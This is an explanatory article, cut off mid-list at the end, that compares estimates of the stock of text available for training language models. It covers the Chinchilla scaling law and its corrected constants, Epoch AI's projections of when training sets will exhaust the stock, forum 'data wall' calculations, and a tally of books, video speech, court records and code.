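# How much text exists to train language models: independent estimates compared with Epoch AI's

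## The scaling law behind the question, and the 2022 warning about data

A large language model is a computer program that learns from written text to predict how a text continues. Its developers train it on web pages, books, articles and computer code, and they have generally got better models by using more text. But the amount of text people have written is limited. Several analysts have tried to estimate how much text worth training on exists and how soon developers might use it up. The research institute Epoch AI published estimates in 2022 and 2024. Outside Epoch, the best-known attempts are "chinchilla's wild implications", a post of July 2022 by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, and a tally of sources that the blog Educating Silicon published in 2024.

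Analysts measure text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. A token is about 0.75 to 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens (1T) is roughly eight million books of 100,000 words each. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. For every token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to correct the parameters. The blog essay *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023) estimates that 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for a week at half their peak speed, supply about 1.9 × 10²² operations for around $43,000. The largest models of early 2022 took tens of times more compute.

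Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Models with lower loss are usually more useful, but not always. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* cites a Google test of two models trained with equal compute, in which the 16.1-billion-parameter model did better on practical tasks than the 9.5-billion-parameter model despite having a higher loss.

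### The Chinchilla law

Until 2022 developers mostly followed a 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, which recommended that a developer with ten times the compute build a model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers following that advice would not run short of text soon. The five largest models at the time had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than about 300 billion tokens.

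Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the compute-optimal split, which is the division of a fixed compute budget between model size and text that gives the lowest loss. They found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Kaplan's team had measured some losses partway through longer training runs, where they are higher than at the end of a properly finished short run, and this biased its result towards larger models.

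To test the finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. It outperformed Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

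They also fitted a formula to their runs, with N for parameters, D for tokens and L for loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model's limited size, which remains even after perfect training. The third is the penalty for limited text, and it shrinks as D grows, from about 0.16 at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to about 0.08 at 15 trillion. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, because Chinchilla's extra text lowered the loss more than its smaller size raised it. Gopher's shortage of text looks severe on these numbers, because even an infinitely large model, with no size penalty, would have a loss of 1.941 on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937.

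The rule of thumb that a compute-optimal model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla's own proportions. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Megatron-Turing NLG, the 530-billion-parameter model that was the largest of its type in early 2022, and estimates that it would have needed 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text. Twenty times 530 billion is 10.6 trillion, and the projections of Hoffmann and colleagues give 11.0 trillion for a model of almost that size. The model's developers had used 270 billion tokens, about one fortieth of the 11 trillion estimate. Chinchilla's training had already repeated some of its data, with 1.24 passes through the main web portion of its collection and 3.4 through its copy of Wikipedia.

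### nostalgebraist's post and Epoch's first estimate

Hoffmann and colleagues called for larger datasets but did not ask whether enough text existed. Four months later, nostalgebraist took up that question in a post. This account of the post relies on later papers' descriptions. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) reports that nostalgebraist estimated the stock of high-quality text, applied the Chinchilla law, and concluded that there was too little for a compute-optimal model more than 1.6 times Chinchilla's size. That limit is about 112 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020, so if the conclusion was right, developers had already built models too large to train compute-optimally on the available high-quality text.

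The post set an agenda. Villalobos and colleagues, who worked with Epoch, presented their own paper as an improvement on it, and the summary on Epoch's website, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), starts from its argument. Muennighoff and colleagues credit the post and the Epoch paper together with the question behind their own experiments, which was what to do once the text runs out. (They found that training on the same text up to four times costs almost nothing in loss.)

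Epoch's first answer came in the autumn of 2022, and it separated good text from text in general. For the good text, Villalobos and colleagues looked at what went into three existing training collections. About half was material scraped from the web, and much of the rest was books, scientific papers and code. They then estimated how much of those last three existed:

- digitised books: 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words
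- scientific papers: 0.6 to 1 trillion words, from up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words
- public code on the hosting site GitHub: the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words

They assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30 to 50% of any good training collection, and so scaled the sum up to 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 11T tokens, with a range of 6T to 21T. Epoch later rounded it to 10T.

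This is a quality-filtered stock, meaning text good enough to train on, with each text counted once. Its weak point is the assumption that the training datasets of 2022 mixed their sources in the right proportions. Nobody had measured how much good text the web held, so the method used those proportions to infer the amount from the supply of books, papers and code. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* dropped that assumption in 2024 and raised the figure.

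Epoch used "low-quality text" to mean all text before filtering. Villalobos and colleagues combined five rough methods, based on quantities ranging from the size of web crawls to the volume of digitally recorded speech, and estimated that there were between 69 trillion and 71,000 trillion words, or about 90T to 90,000T tokens. By their interpretation, a company like Google could probably access 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together could access 1,000 trillion, while reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's calls and messages.

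Training sets were growing by more than 50% a year and the stock of high-quality text by 4 or 5%, so at those rates training would eventually exhaust the stock. Epoch projected the growth of training sets in two ways, from past trends and from the compute likely to be available. Both gave 2024 as the median date for exhausting high-quality text, with 90% intervals from 2023 to 2025. For low-quality text the medians were 2032 and 2040, and Epoch summarized the overall range as 2030 to 2050.

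In the same summary, Epoch put the chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%. This was low despite the forecast of running out within two years because the forecast dates assumed that current trends would continue with no major gains in data efficiency, which Epoch itself called unrealistic. It expected developers to get more out of each text, to find good material inside poor sources, and perhaps to train on text written by models. The 20% is the geometric mean of estimates from a poll of some of Epoch's own staff, not an output of the model.

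Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, had a training set of 15T tokens, according to *On AI scaling*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. That is more than Epoch's central estimate of 10T for all the good text that existed, but within its range. Epoch concluded that it had undercounted good web text, though one could also read the size of Llama 3's training set as the forecast coming true on schedule.

### The error in the fitted constants

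The argument had a second weak point, in the law itself. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula at Epoch. The original data were not public, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Leaving out five outliers, they fitted the same equation and got noticeably different constants:

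L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

Two mistakes explained most of the gap. The published exponent on text, 0.28, was rounded from 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The more serious mistake was that the program searching for the best constants stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained why the published margins of error were implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

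On the page announcing the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues list nostalgebraist's post and several of Epoch's own works among those that had relied on the faulty values. The correction affects the argument because it changes the relative sizes of the two penalties.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size penalty, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty, 1.4T tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
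| Data penalty, 15T tokens | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| Optimal tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

Under the old constants, limited text added twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited size did, so data looked like the obvious bottleneck. The new constants make the two penalties nearly equal. An infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would now beat Chinchilla, with a loss of 1.95 against 1.97, whereas under the old constants it would not. A model of about 2.2 trillion parameters trained on the same text would match Chinchilla, using nearly seven times the compute. This calculation is somewhat doubtful, because the five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded were the runs with the least text per parameter, and they did worse than the formula predicts. Still, size can substitute for text more than the old constants implied.

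Correcting the formula also lowers the estimate of how much text a model needs. For a model of 520 billion parameters, the faulty formula gives 43.5T tokens, while the most direct of DeepMind's other methods gives 11.0T. The correction also affects nostalgebraist's limit, which Villalobos and colleagues report only as a multiple of Chinchilla's size. A model 1.6 times as large as Chinchilla needs about 2.2T tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, but nearly 8T at 70.

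The correction weakens the claim that data was by far the scarcer input in 2022, but the core of the argument still holds. DeepMind's two other methods, which estimated the best split directly from the training runs without the formula, had already pointed to 20 tokens per parameter, and the corrected fit agrees with them. Training text must still grow as fast as models do, so a hundredfold increase in compute still requires ten times the text, while the stock of text grows by a few per cent a year. *On AI scaling* also concludes, in a note on the post, that the law is wrong but the conclusion holds.

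Later checks have mostly supported the 20-to-1 rule. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the DeepMind paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%, refitted the law with each possible count, and got a ratio of about 20 every time. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible statistical models fit the runs better than the three-term formula, but still imply that size and text should grow at nearly equal rates. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), the rates may be equal because both penalties fall with an exponent of about one third, as the corrected constants suggest, which would keep the best ratio the same at any scale.

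The ratio is much less certain for models far larger than Chinchilla. At 10²⁶ operations, the corrected fit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, so a stock of 10T tokens could suit a model with anywhere from 250 billion to 2.5 trillion parameters. A comment under *On AI scaling* gives a ratio of 37 for the largest Llama 3 model, and ratios three to six times higher for sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

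The 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore overtrain small models on purpose, giving them far more text than the rule prescribes. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, needed 0.16T tokens under the rule, but Meta trained it on about 15T.

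## Estimates from counts of web pages and crawls

In 2022 Epoch had only inferred how much good text was on the web. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated the web's size directly, by multiplying the number of pages Google lists by the amount of text on an average page. They then adjusted the total for quality and for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. Forum writers have made similar calculations with rougher inputs. Most start from about as much good text as Epoch does, but they differ over how many times a model can usefully train on it and how large the model should be.

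### Counting pages

The indexed web means the pages that search engines list. To estimate how many Google lists, Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words ranging from very common to rare. They measured how often each word appears in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, Google's index would hold about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

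That interval is the spread of the single-word estimates. Random errors would largely cancel out across the 100 words, so the more serious risk is an error shared by all the estimates. Villalobos and colleagues took their result counts from Google's API, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words. With the search page's numbers, the median would be about 125 billion pages. The estimate could also be too low, since a 2024 article by Shepard in their reference list puts the index at 400 billion documents.

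For the amount of text on a page they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small non-profit collects with an automatic program called a crawler. The average page there has about 7,000 bytes of plain text (in English, a byte is roughly one letter), and a token takes up about 4 bytes. So:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440T tokens

Epoch AI's published figure is 510T tokens, with a 95% interval of 130T to 2,100T. It comes from a simulation that draws each input from a range, such as 2 to 5 for bytes per token. That range extends proportionally much further below 4 than above it, which probably explains why the simulated figure is higher than the one calculated with 4 bytes per token. The 510T is a raw stock, which includes low-quality text. As a ceiling, Epoch AI estimated from the number of internet users that the whole web, including private platforms,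 holds about 3,100T.

Common Crawl has 75 billion unique URLs, or about 130T tokens by the same arithmetic, so Google's index is three to four times as large. People who say that models have already been trained on "the whole internet" usually mean that developers have used most of Common Crawl. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report, quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who calls its share of the web "very, very small". A commenter on the LessWrong post *The data wall is important* says Google's index is ten times the size of Common Crawl and adds that the Internet Archive has a separate crawl with better coverage of Chinese sites.

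This is a good objection to treating Common Crawl as the limit, but Epoch's model already scales up to Google's index. An index ten times the size of Common Crawl would hold 1,300T, which is within Epoch's interval. Training sets have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so a multiple of ten instead of four would delay running out of text by only about a year. Another commenter doubted that the missing pages are worth much, because people who put effort into their writing usually make it easy to find. The first commenter replied that a crawler's starting points also matter, and that good Chinese pages can be hard to reach from English ones.

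Baack found that Common Crawl is not a representative sample of the indexed web. The crawler favours sites that many other sites link to, its coverage leans towards English, and a growing number of sites, including Facebook and the New York Times, block it from most or all of their pages. This matters for Epoch's estimate because Epoch assumed the sample was fair and took both its page length and its word frequencies from Common Crawl data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if only 20% of the web is in English, rather than 45% as in Common Crawl, their total should be up to 2.25 times higher. But if the pages outside Common Crawl are shorter than those inside, the total should be lower.

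### From raw text to effective stock

No standard measure of text quality exists, so Villalobos and colleagues looked at how much web text other researchers had discarded without harming their models. Quality filtering removed about 30% of the data for RefinedWeb, and Marion and colleagues got their best results from a tenth of the original crawl. From these studies, Villalobos and colleagues judged, with 95% confidence, that developers could use between 10 and 40% of web text after deduplication, which is the removal of repeated copies. The high end of this range gives a stock four times as large as the low end. The result may be somewhat high, because the page count excludes repeated addresses but not the same text at different addresses.

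The adjustment for repetition has better evidence behind it. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens of training, on parts of C4, a cleaned extract from Common Crawl. In one set of experiments they kept the compute fixed and varied how much of the text was new. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They then fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated dataset is worth, where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass:

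effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Under the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, four passes over a text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. The formula overestimates the benefit of very many passes because it cannot represent training runs that get worse with more repetition, as some did at 44 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding Python code to the training set could double the effective amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language.

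In another set of experiments, they kept the text fixed and increased the model size and the number of passes over the text. With 100 million tokens, the lowest loss took 20 to 60 times as many passes and parameters as under the usual rule, and about 7,000 times as much compute. Developers can therefore get a lot more out of a small dataset, but only by using far more compute.

Villalobos and colleagues read these results as allowing a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times. They cut the upper end to 5, because developers usually make between one and four passes and a gain of 15 would take a very large number. By the formula, a gain of 5 takes between five and six passes. Multiplying the quality-filtered stock by this gain gives what Epoch calls the effective stock. With each range at its midpoint in proportional terms:

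- 510T × 20% ≈ 100T of quality-filtered text
- 100T × 4 ≈ 400T of effective stock

The summary on Epoch's website, also by Villalobos and colleagues, gives about 300T, with a 90% interval of 100T to 1,000T, compared with 400T in the paper. The summary describes the gain from repetition as 2 to 5 times, a range with a lower midpoint than the paper's, which gives about 320T. Growth of the web may also explain part of the difference, because the paper's figure is for the time when models would use the whole stock, and Epoch assumed that the web grows by up to 10% a year.

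The summary gives two reasons for raising the 2022 estimate of 10T. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than hand-picked collections, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. Together these factors give 100T to 250T, a little below the headline estimate of 300T, so the factors are probably rounded. In the 2024 model, the quality-filtered stock is about 100T before repetition, ten times the 2022 estimate.

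### When training would use it all

Villalobos and colleagues define full use as the point at which a single model's training set is as large as the effective stock. As in 2022, they projected the growth of training sets from both past trends and compute, and weighted the two equally. The trend was now 2.4-fold growth a year from about 10T, and for the compute projection they assumed 20 tokens per parameter. Their median date for full use is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032, and a training run of that size would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

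Overtraining brings forward the date of full use. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, it comes in 2027, at only about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. With a hundred times, Villalobos and colleagues expected it by 2025. No developer is known to have come close to full use. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov, gives 36T tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40T for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. These figures fit Epoch's main trend well, since 2.4-fold growth from Llama 3's 15T the year before would have given 36T. Some developers, including those of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, have not disclosed their token counts.

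Progress would not stop as soon as developers had used all the text, because they could build larger models with the same amount of text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, with 300T tokens this could bring the same benefit as up to 100 times more compute spent in the usual way, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They expected this approach to sustain slowing progress for three to six years.

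In a later report on what might limit training up to 2030, Epoch AI took the same view of the web but calculated slightly differently. It estimated that the indexed web holds about 500T tokens after deduplication, and that using all of it once would support a training run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ operations, a size that training would reach in about five years at the current growth in compute. This calculation leaves out the quality filter, which would keep a fifth of the text, and repetition, which would then give a fourfold gain, but the two nearly cancel out.

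The larger revision in that report added images and video, which raised the range to between 400T and 20,000T effective tokens. The top of the range depends on generous assumptions, including that each of ten passes through the data counts as much as new data. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, ten passes are equivalent to one pass through less than eight times as much unique data.

### The "data wall" posts

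Forum writers call the point where text runs short the data wall, and usually express it as the largest training run that the available text can support. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024) puts it at 1.6 × 10²⁹ operations, about three times Epoch's 5 × 10²⁸. The author is probably Nesov, whose later posts follow the same reasoning. The post assumes there are 100T tokens of text worth keeping. This matches the middle of Epoch's quality-filtered range, but it is not independent support for Epoch because the post does not estimate the number itself.

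The difference comes from what happens to the 100T afterwards. The formula for training compute can be rewritten as 6 × tokens² ÷ tokens per parameter. Epoch has 400T effective tokens and 20 tokens per parameter. The post has 100T tokens read 20 times, or 2,000T, and 150 tokens per parameter:

- Epoch: 6 × (4 × 10¹⁴)² ÷ 20 ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations
- *Musings*: 6 × (2 × 10¹⁵)² ÷ 150 = 1.6 × 10²⁹ operations

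Using five times as many tokens raises the limit 25-fold, but using 7.5 times as many tokens per parameter lowers it 7.5-fold. The two limits look fairly close only because these changes partly offset each other. Combining the 20 passes with Epoch's 20 tokens per parameter would give 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations, while combining Epoch's 400T with 150 tokens per parameter would give 6.4 × 10²⁷. The same 100T of text can therefore produce limits that differ nearly 200-fold.

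Both of the post's assumptions are shaky. By the repetition formula, 20 passes through 100T tokens are equivalent to about 1,200T tokens of new text, not the 2,000T the post assumes. Its figure of 150 tokens per parameter starts from Meta's estimate of about 41 for its largest Llama 3 model. The post extrapolates that to 70 for a much larger run, then roughly doubles it because small experiments with repeated text favoured smaller models. Those experiments used about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 30 billion times fewer than the larger run. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* itself says the best ratio at high compute could be anywhere from 20 to 200.

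Nesov's later posts use quite different inputs. Under the heading "Peak Data" in *What o3 becomes by 2028*, Nesov (2024) guesses that at least 50T tokens in Common Crawl are of some use. Training on them five times would support a run of 6 × 10²⁷ operations, and training on them fifteen times would support about 5 × 10²⁸, with some loss of quality. The higher figure happens to equal Epoch's limit, but Nesov assumes half as much text, far more repetition and three times as many tokens per parameter.

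| | Different tokens | Passes | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues | 100T | about 4 | 20 | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* | 100T | 20 | 150 | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Nesov, December 2024, few passes | 50T | 5 | 60 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Nesov, December 2024, many passes | 50T | 15 | 60 | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 100T | 14 | 240 | 5 × 10²⁸ |

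The ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter in the last row is for a very sparse model. *Slowdown After 2028* gets it by multiplying Meta's ratio of about 40 by six, a factor from experiments published in January 2025. At 240, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would need 400T tokens, which is Epoch's entire effective stock, at less than a tenth of Epoch's compute. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ would need 1,400T, or 14 passes through 100T, which Nesov doubted would work well.

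A commenter under that post questioned whether the repetition results apply at this scale, since Muennighoff and colleagues never trained on more than 0.9T tokens in total. A dataset of tens of trillions may already contain the same facts many times in different words, and then further passes would add less than the formula predicts. The reply was that adding poor new text can be worse than repeating good text, as in one of the experiments, where training twice on the better half of a dataset beat training once on all of it. Both points could be true, and nobody in the discussion had results from larger datasets.

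By mid-2026 Nesov had largely stopped relying on heavy repetition of data. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* (Nesov, 2026) assumes up to 200T different tokens, perhaps half of them text, which still gives about 100T tokens of text. It projects that the shortage will begin in 2027, a year before Epoch's median date, when the largest models would ideally train on 350T tokens. The ideal amount rises to 4.5 times the available data by 2028 and fifteen times by 2031. Nesov makes up for each shortfall by increasing the number of passes and the model size by the same factor. The 2031 model therefore trains for only 3.9 passes over the data but has about four times as many active parameters as it would with unlimited data.

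That run would take 2.2 × 10²⁹ operations, more than the limit in the October 2024 post, and would repeat its data a fifth as many times. On this approach, a shortage of text makes each training run less efficient but no longer sets a maximum size. A comment under the post includes a guess that the largest model in 2028 would have about 20 times the effective compute of its 2026 predecessor, compared with 30 times if there were enough data.

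## Adding up the sources one by one: the Educating Silicon tally of 2024

Estimates that count web pages leave out a lot of text, such as books, court records and speech in videos. The blog Educating Silicon estimated the size of each of these sources in a post of 9 May 2024, "How much LLM training data is there, in the limit?". It concluded that the public text worth training on, in all languages, is roughly ten times what Meta used to train Llama 3.

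The blog's author is Mark Cummins, a roboticist who later became an investor. Educating Silicon's *About* page gives only his first name, but it mentions a doctorate on FAB-MAP, a method robots use to recognise places, and a few years at Google. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mark Cummins* page lists a FAB-MAP paper. While at Google, he co-wrote *PhotoOCR* (Bissacco, Cummins and colleagues, 2013), which describes a program for reading text in photographs. To guess unclear words, the program used a simple language model that looked at four-word sequences and was trained on 1.3T tokens of English, compared with 0.3T tokens for GPT-3 seven years later.

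For most kinds of text, Cummins multiplied the number of items by their average length in words, then divided by 0.75 to get tokens. For web text he started from FineWeb, a dataset of filtered English text that the company Hugging Face made from Common Crawl, and for code he started from The Stack v2, a dataset of publicly accessible code.

| Kind of text | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered English web text | 15T | size of FineWeb |
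| Similar web text in other languages | 18T | English is 45% of Common Crawl |
| All good web text | 60T to 160T | a guess |
| All books | 21T | 180 million titles × 90,000 words |
| Speech on YouTube | 7T | 14.7 billion videos, a quarter of them useful |
| US federal court documents | 2.7T | over 1 billion documents of about 9 pages |
| Academic articles | 1T | 180 million articles × 4,500 words |
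| Public code | 0.8T | size of the Stack v2 |

### Books, videos and court records

For books, Cummins began with Google's estimate that 130 million different titles existed in 2010. Mainstream publishers add up to 1 million a year, and with self-published books the figure may be as high as 4 million. He used the higher rate:

180 million titles × 90,000 words ≈ 16 trillion words, or 21T tokens

Without the self-published books, the total would be about 17T. Developers can get far less text than either total. Google has scanned about 40 million books, or 4.8T tokens, but as far as Cummins knew, nobody outside the company had copied them. Shadow libraries, which distribute books without permission, hold 31 million, or just under 4T. Even if the two collections did not overlap, more than half of all titles would be in neither.

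The YouTube line starts from an academic estimate of 14.7 billion public videos. In the researchers' sample, 54% of videos had speech in the first minute and 18% showed someone talking to the camera. Cummins chose 25% as the share with useful speech, and assumed 140 words a minute:

14.7 billion × 25% × 615 seconds × 140 words a minute ≈ 5.2 trillion words, or 7T tokens

The estimate would be 5T with 18% and 15T with 54%. The average length of 615 seconds is also a concern, because half of all videos last a minute or less and a small number of very long ones account for most of the average. If people talk less in those than in ordinary videos, 7T is too high. The same method gives 4.9T for TikTok and 0.75T for podcasts. Cummins could find few figures for radio and television, and he guessed that their accessible archives hold less than 1T combined.

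US federal courts publish their documents through an electronic system called PACER, which held over 1 billion of them in 2014, with an average of 9.1 pages. Cummins looked at a few and judged that a typical page has 200 words:

1 billion × 9.1 pages × 200 words ≈ 1.8 trillion words

He raised this to 2 trillion words, or 2.7T tokens, to allow for growth since 2014. Ten per cent is a small allowance for ten years, but much of the text is boilerplate, so the useful part may still be smaller than his estimate. PACER charges 10 cents a page, so downloading everything would cost about $1 billion, and a free archive has only about 1% of the documents. Other countries generally make less available. An open collection of German court decisions has 0.05T tokens, and its makers believe it contains 1% of all German decisions.

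Cummins's estimate of 0.8 trillion words for academic articles falls within Epoch's 2022 range of 0.6 to 1 trillion, which assumed slightly fewer but longer papers. Many of these articles are behind paywalls, and nearly all are PDFs, some of which a developer would have to convert with text-recognition software.

### The totals

Cummins estimated that developers could collect 40T to 90T tokens of English text and 100T to 200T in all languages. The post does not show the addition, and two different sums roughly match the larger total. If the guess for web text excludes the 33T from Common Crawl, adding the two gives 98T to 193T of web text alone. If it includes the 33T, adding about 39T from the other public sources, counting every book but no social media, gives a total of 99T to 199T.

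The first sum is probably the intended one, because the post describes the English part of the guess as additional. If so, the totals include no books, court records or speech. Under either sum, most of the text comes from the web, so the total's reliability depends mainly on the web estimate.

Private text, mostly email and stored messages, would raise the total to about 2,000T. Cummins considered private text off limits for any responsible company.

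### Web text outside Common Crawl

The first version of the post assumed that Common Crawl held most of the useful text on ordinary web pages, but several readers wrote to say that it did not. Cummins then added a guess of 30T to 75T more tokens in English, and 65T to 160T in all languages, based on what he called "extremely crude reasoning". He links to that reasoning but doesn't explain it in the post, and he asks anyone with a better number to get in touch.

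The guessed range for English is two to five times FineWeb's 15T, and the range for all languages is two to five times Common Crawl's 33T. So Cummins was in effect assuming that the web outside Common Crawl holds two to five times as much good text as Common Crawl does.

The lower half of that range fits the page counts. Villalobos and colleagues put Google's index at three to four times the size of Common Crawl, so two to three times as many pages lie outside Common Crawl as inside it. But the guess also depends on the missing pages being as good as the collected ones. They are probably worse on average, because Common Crawl's crawler favours sites that many others link to. A multiple of five therefore looks too high for ordinary web pages. The guess excludes PDFs and pages behind a login, which would add to the total.

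A more exact multiple may be impossible to find. When Allison (2025) asked on Common Crawl's mailing list, in *CC as % of the web?*, how much of the open web the archive covers, one respondent answered practically zero, because websites now generate most pages on request, varying them by country, cookies and other details, so the number of possible pages has no limit. This is a good argument against counting pages, but it does not imply an unlimited supply of text, because the variants of a page mostly contain the same words.

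### Duplicates in FineWeb

The 15T of English web text includes many duplicates, because FineWeb combines crawls made since 2013 and popular material turns up in many of them. Hugging Face kept the duplicates because it found that models trained on a fully deduplicated version did worse. According to Cummins, removing them all would shrink the dataset by about 75%, to between 3T and 4T. He kept 15T in his table because that is the amount people train on, but noted that the smaller number is more comparable with his other entries.

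One pass over FineWeb therefore includes each text about four times on average. By the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, four passes over 3T to 4T tokens are equivalent to 11T to 15T tokens of new text. FineWeb's 15T is closer to an effective stock than to a quality-filtered one, so multiplying it by four to allow for repetition would count the same gain twice.

The same correction applies to the other web lines. Cummins got the 18T for other languages by scaling up FineWeb, so with copies removed, Common Crawl's good text would come to 7T to 9T in all languages, compared with 33T in the table. If his guess for the rest of the web is a multiple of the same figures, as its size suggests, the whole web would hold about 20T to 55T tokens of good text without copies. Books would then make up a much larger share of the total than they do in the table, because their 21T already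 counts each title only once. At the low end of the range, they would roughly equal all the good text on the web.

These figures also depend on one filter, and a stricter or looser one would change every web entry in the tally. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report warns that "high quality" is not a well-defined term and that people cannot always recognise quality by looking at a document.

### Disagreements over books and code

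After the post appeared, a reader pointed Cummins to two DeepMind papers that report book lengths. The paper on Gopher used a sample of 4 million books averaging 120,000 tokens, which at 0.75 words per token matches his figure of 90,000 words. The later paper reports 3.42T tokens in 20.5 million English books, or 167,000 tokens each. Cummins took this to be the entire English part of Google Books, but an average of more than 500 pages seemed wrong to him, and he kept his original figure. At 167,000 tokens per book, the Google collection would hold 6.7T tokens instead of 4.8T, and all books 30T instead of 21T.

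The total depends much more on which books are counted than on their length. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a study of how much knowledge a model can store, includes a rough count of English textbooks. It assumes that textbooks overlap so much that 100,000 of them, at 160,000 words each, would cover the content of all the rest. That is 16 billion words, a thousandth of Cummins's figure for all books.

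Another reader, who had written a book of data on software engineering, commented under the post to challenge its count of public code. The reader estimated that Software Heritage, the archive from which the Stack v2 comes, has about 100 million different files. At 64 lines per file and 10 tokens per line, those files would contain 0.064T tokens, a twelfth of the 0.78T in Educating Silicon. But the size of the Stack v2, an actual dataset, is better evidence than a calculation from averages. The reader also guessed that the archive holds 1% or less of all public code. If that is right, the full amount is at least 6.4T, about eight times the post's figure.

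Removing near-copies more strictly and keeping only common languages would cut the Stack v2 by about half. Cummins estimated that all code ever written totals 10T to 30T, most of it private and much of it probably lost.

### Other tallies

Alan D. Thompson, a consultant who tracks language models, compared training needs with library collections two years before Cummins. In a table first published in June 2022 (Thompson, 2023), he applied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter and converted the result into books of 75,000 words. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20T tokens, which he equated with 66.6 million books, more than the Library of Congress has catalogued. Thompson noted that only about 130 million books had ever been published, and concluded that larger models would have to learn from other material too.

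The table's conversion is wrong by a factor of three. It counts each book as 300,000 tokens, but 75,000 words is only about 100,000 tokens, the figure Thompson used in a 2024 update. At that length, 20T tokens would fill 200 million books, more than exist, and 130 million books hold 13T tokens, enough for a model of 650 billion parameters. The correction strengthens Thompson's conclusion, because books run out at a smaller model size than the table shows.

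An unsigned blog post, *Expansive Landscape of LLM Training Data* (2024), used the same method as Cummins two months after him and got a far smaller total:

- web: 3 billion pages × 500 words = 1.5 trillion words
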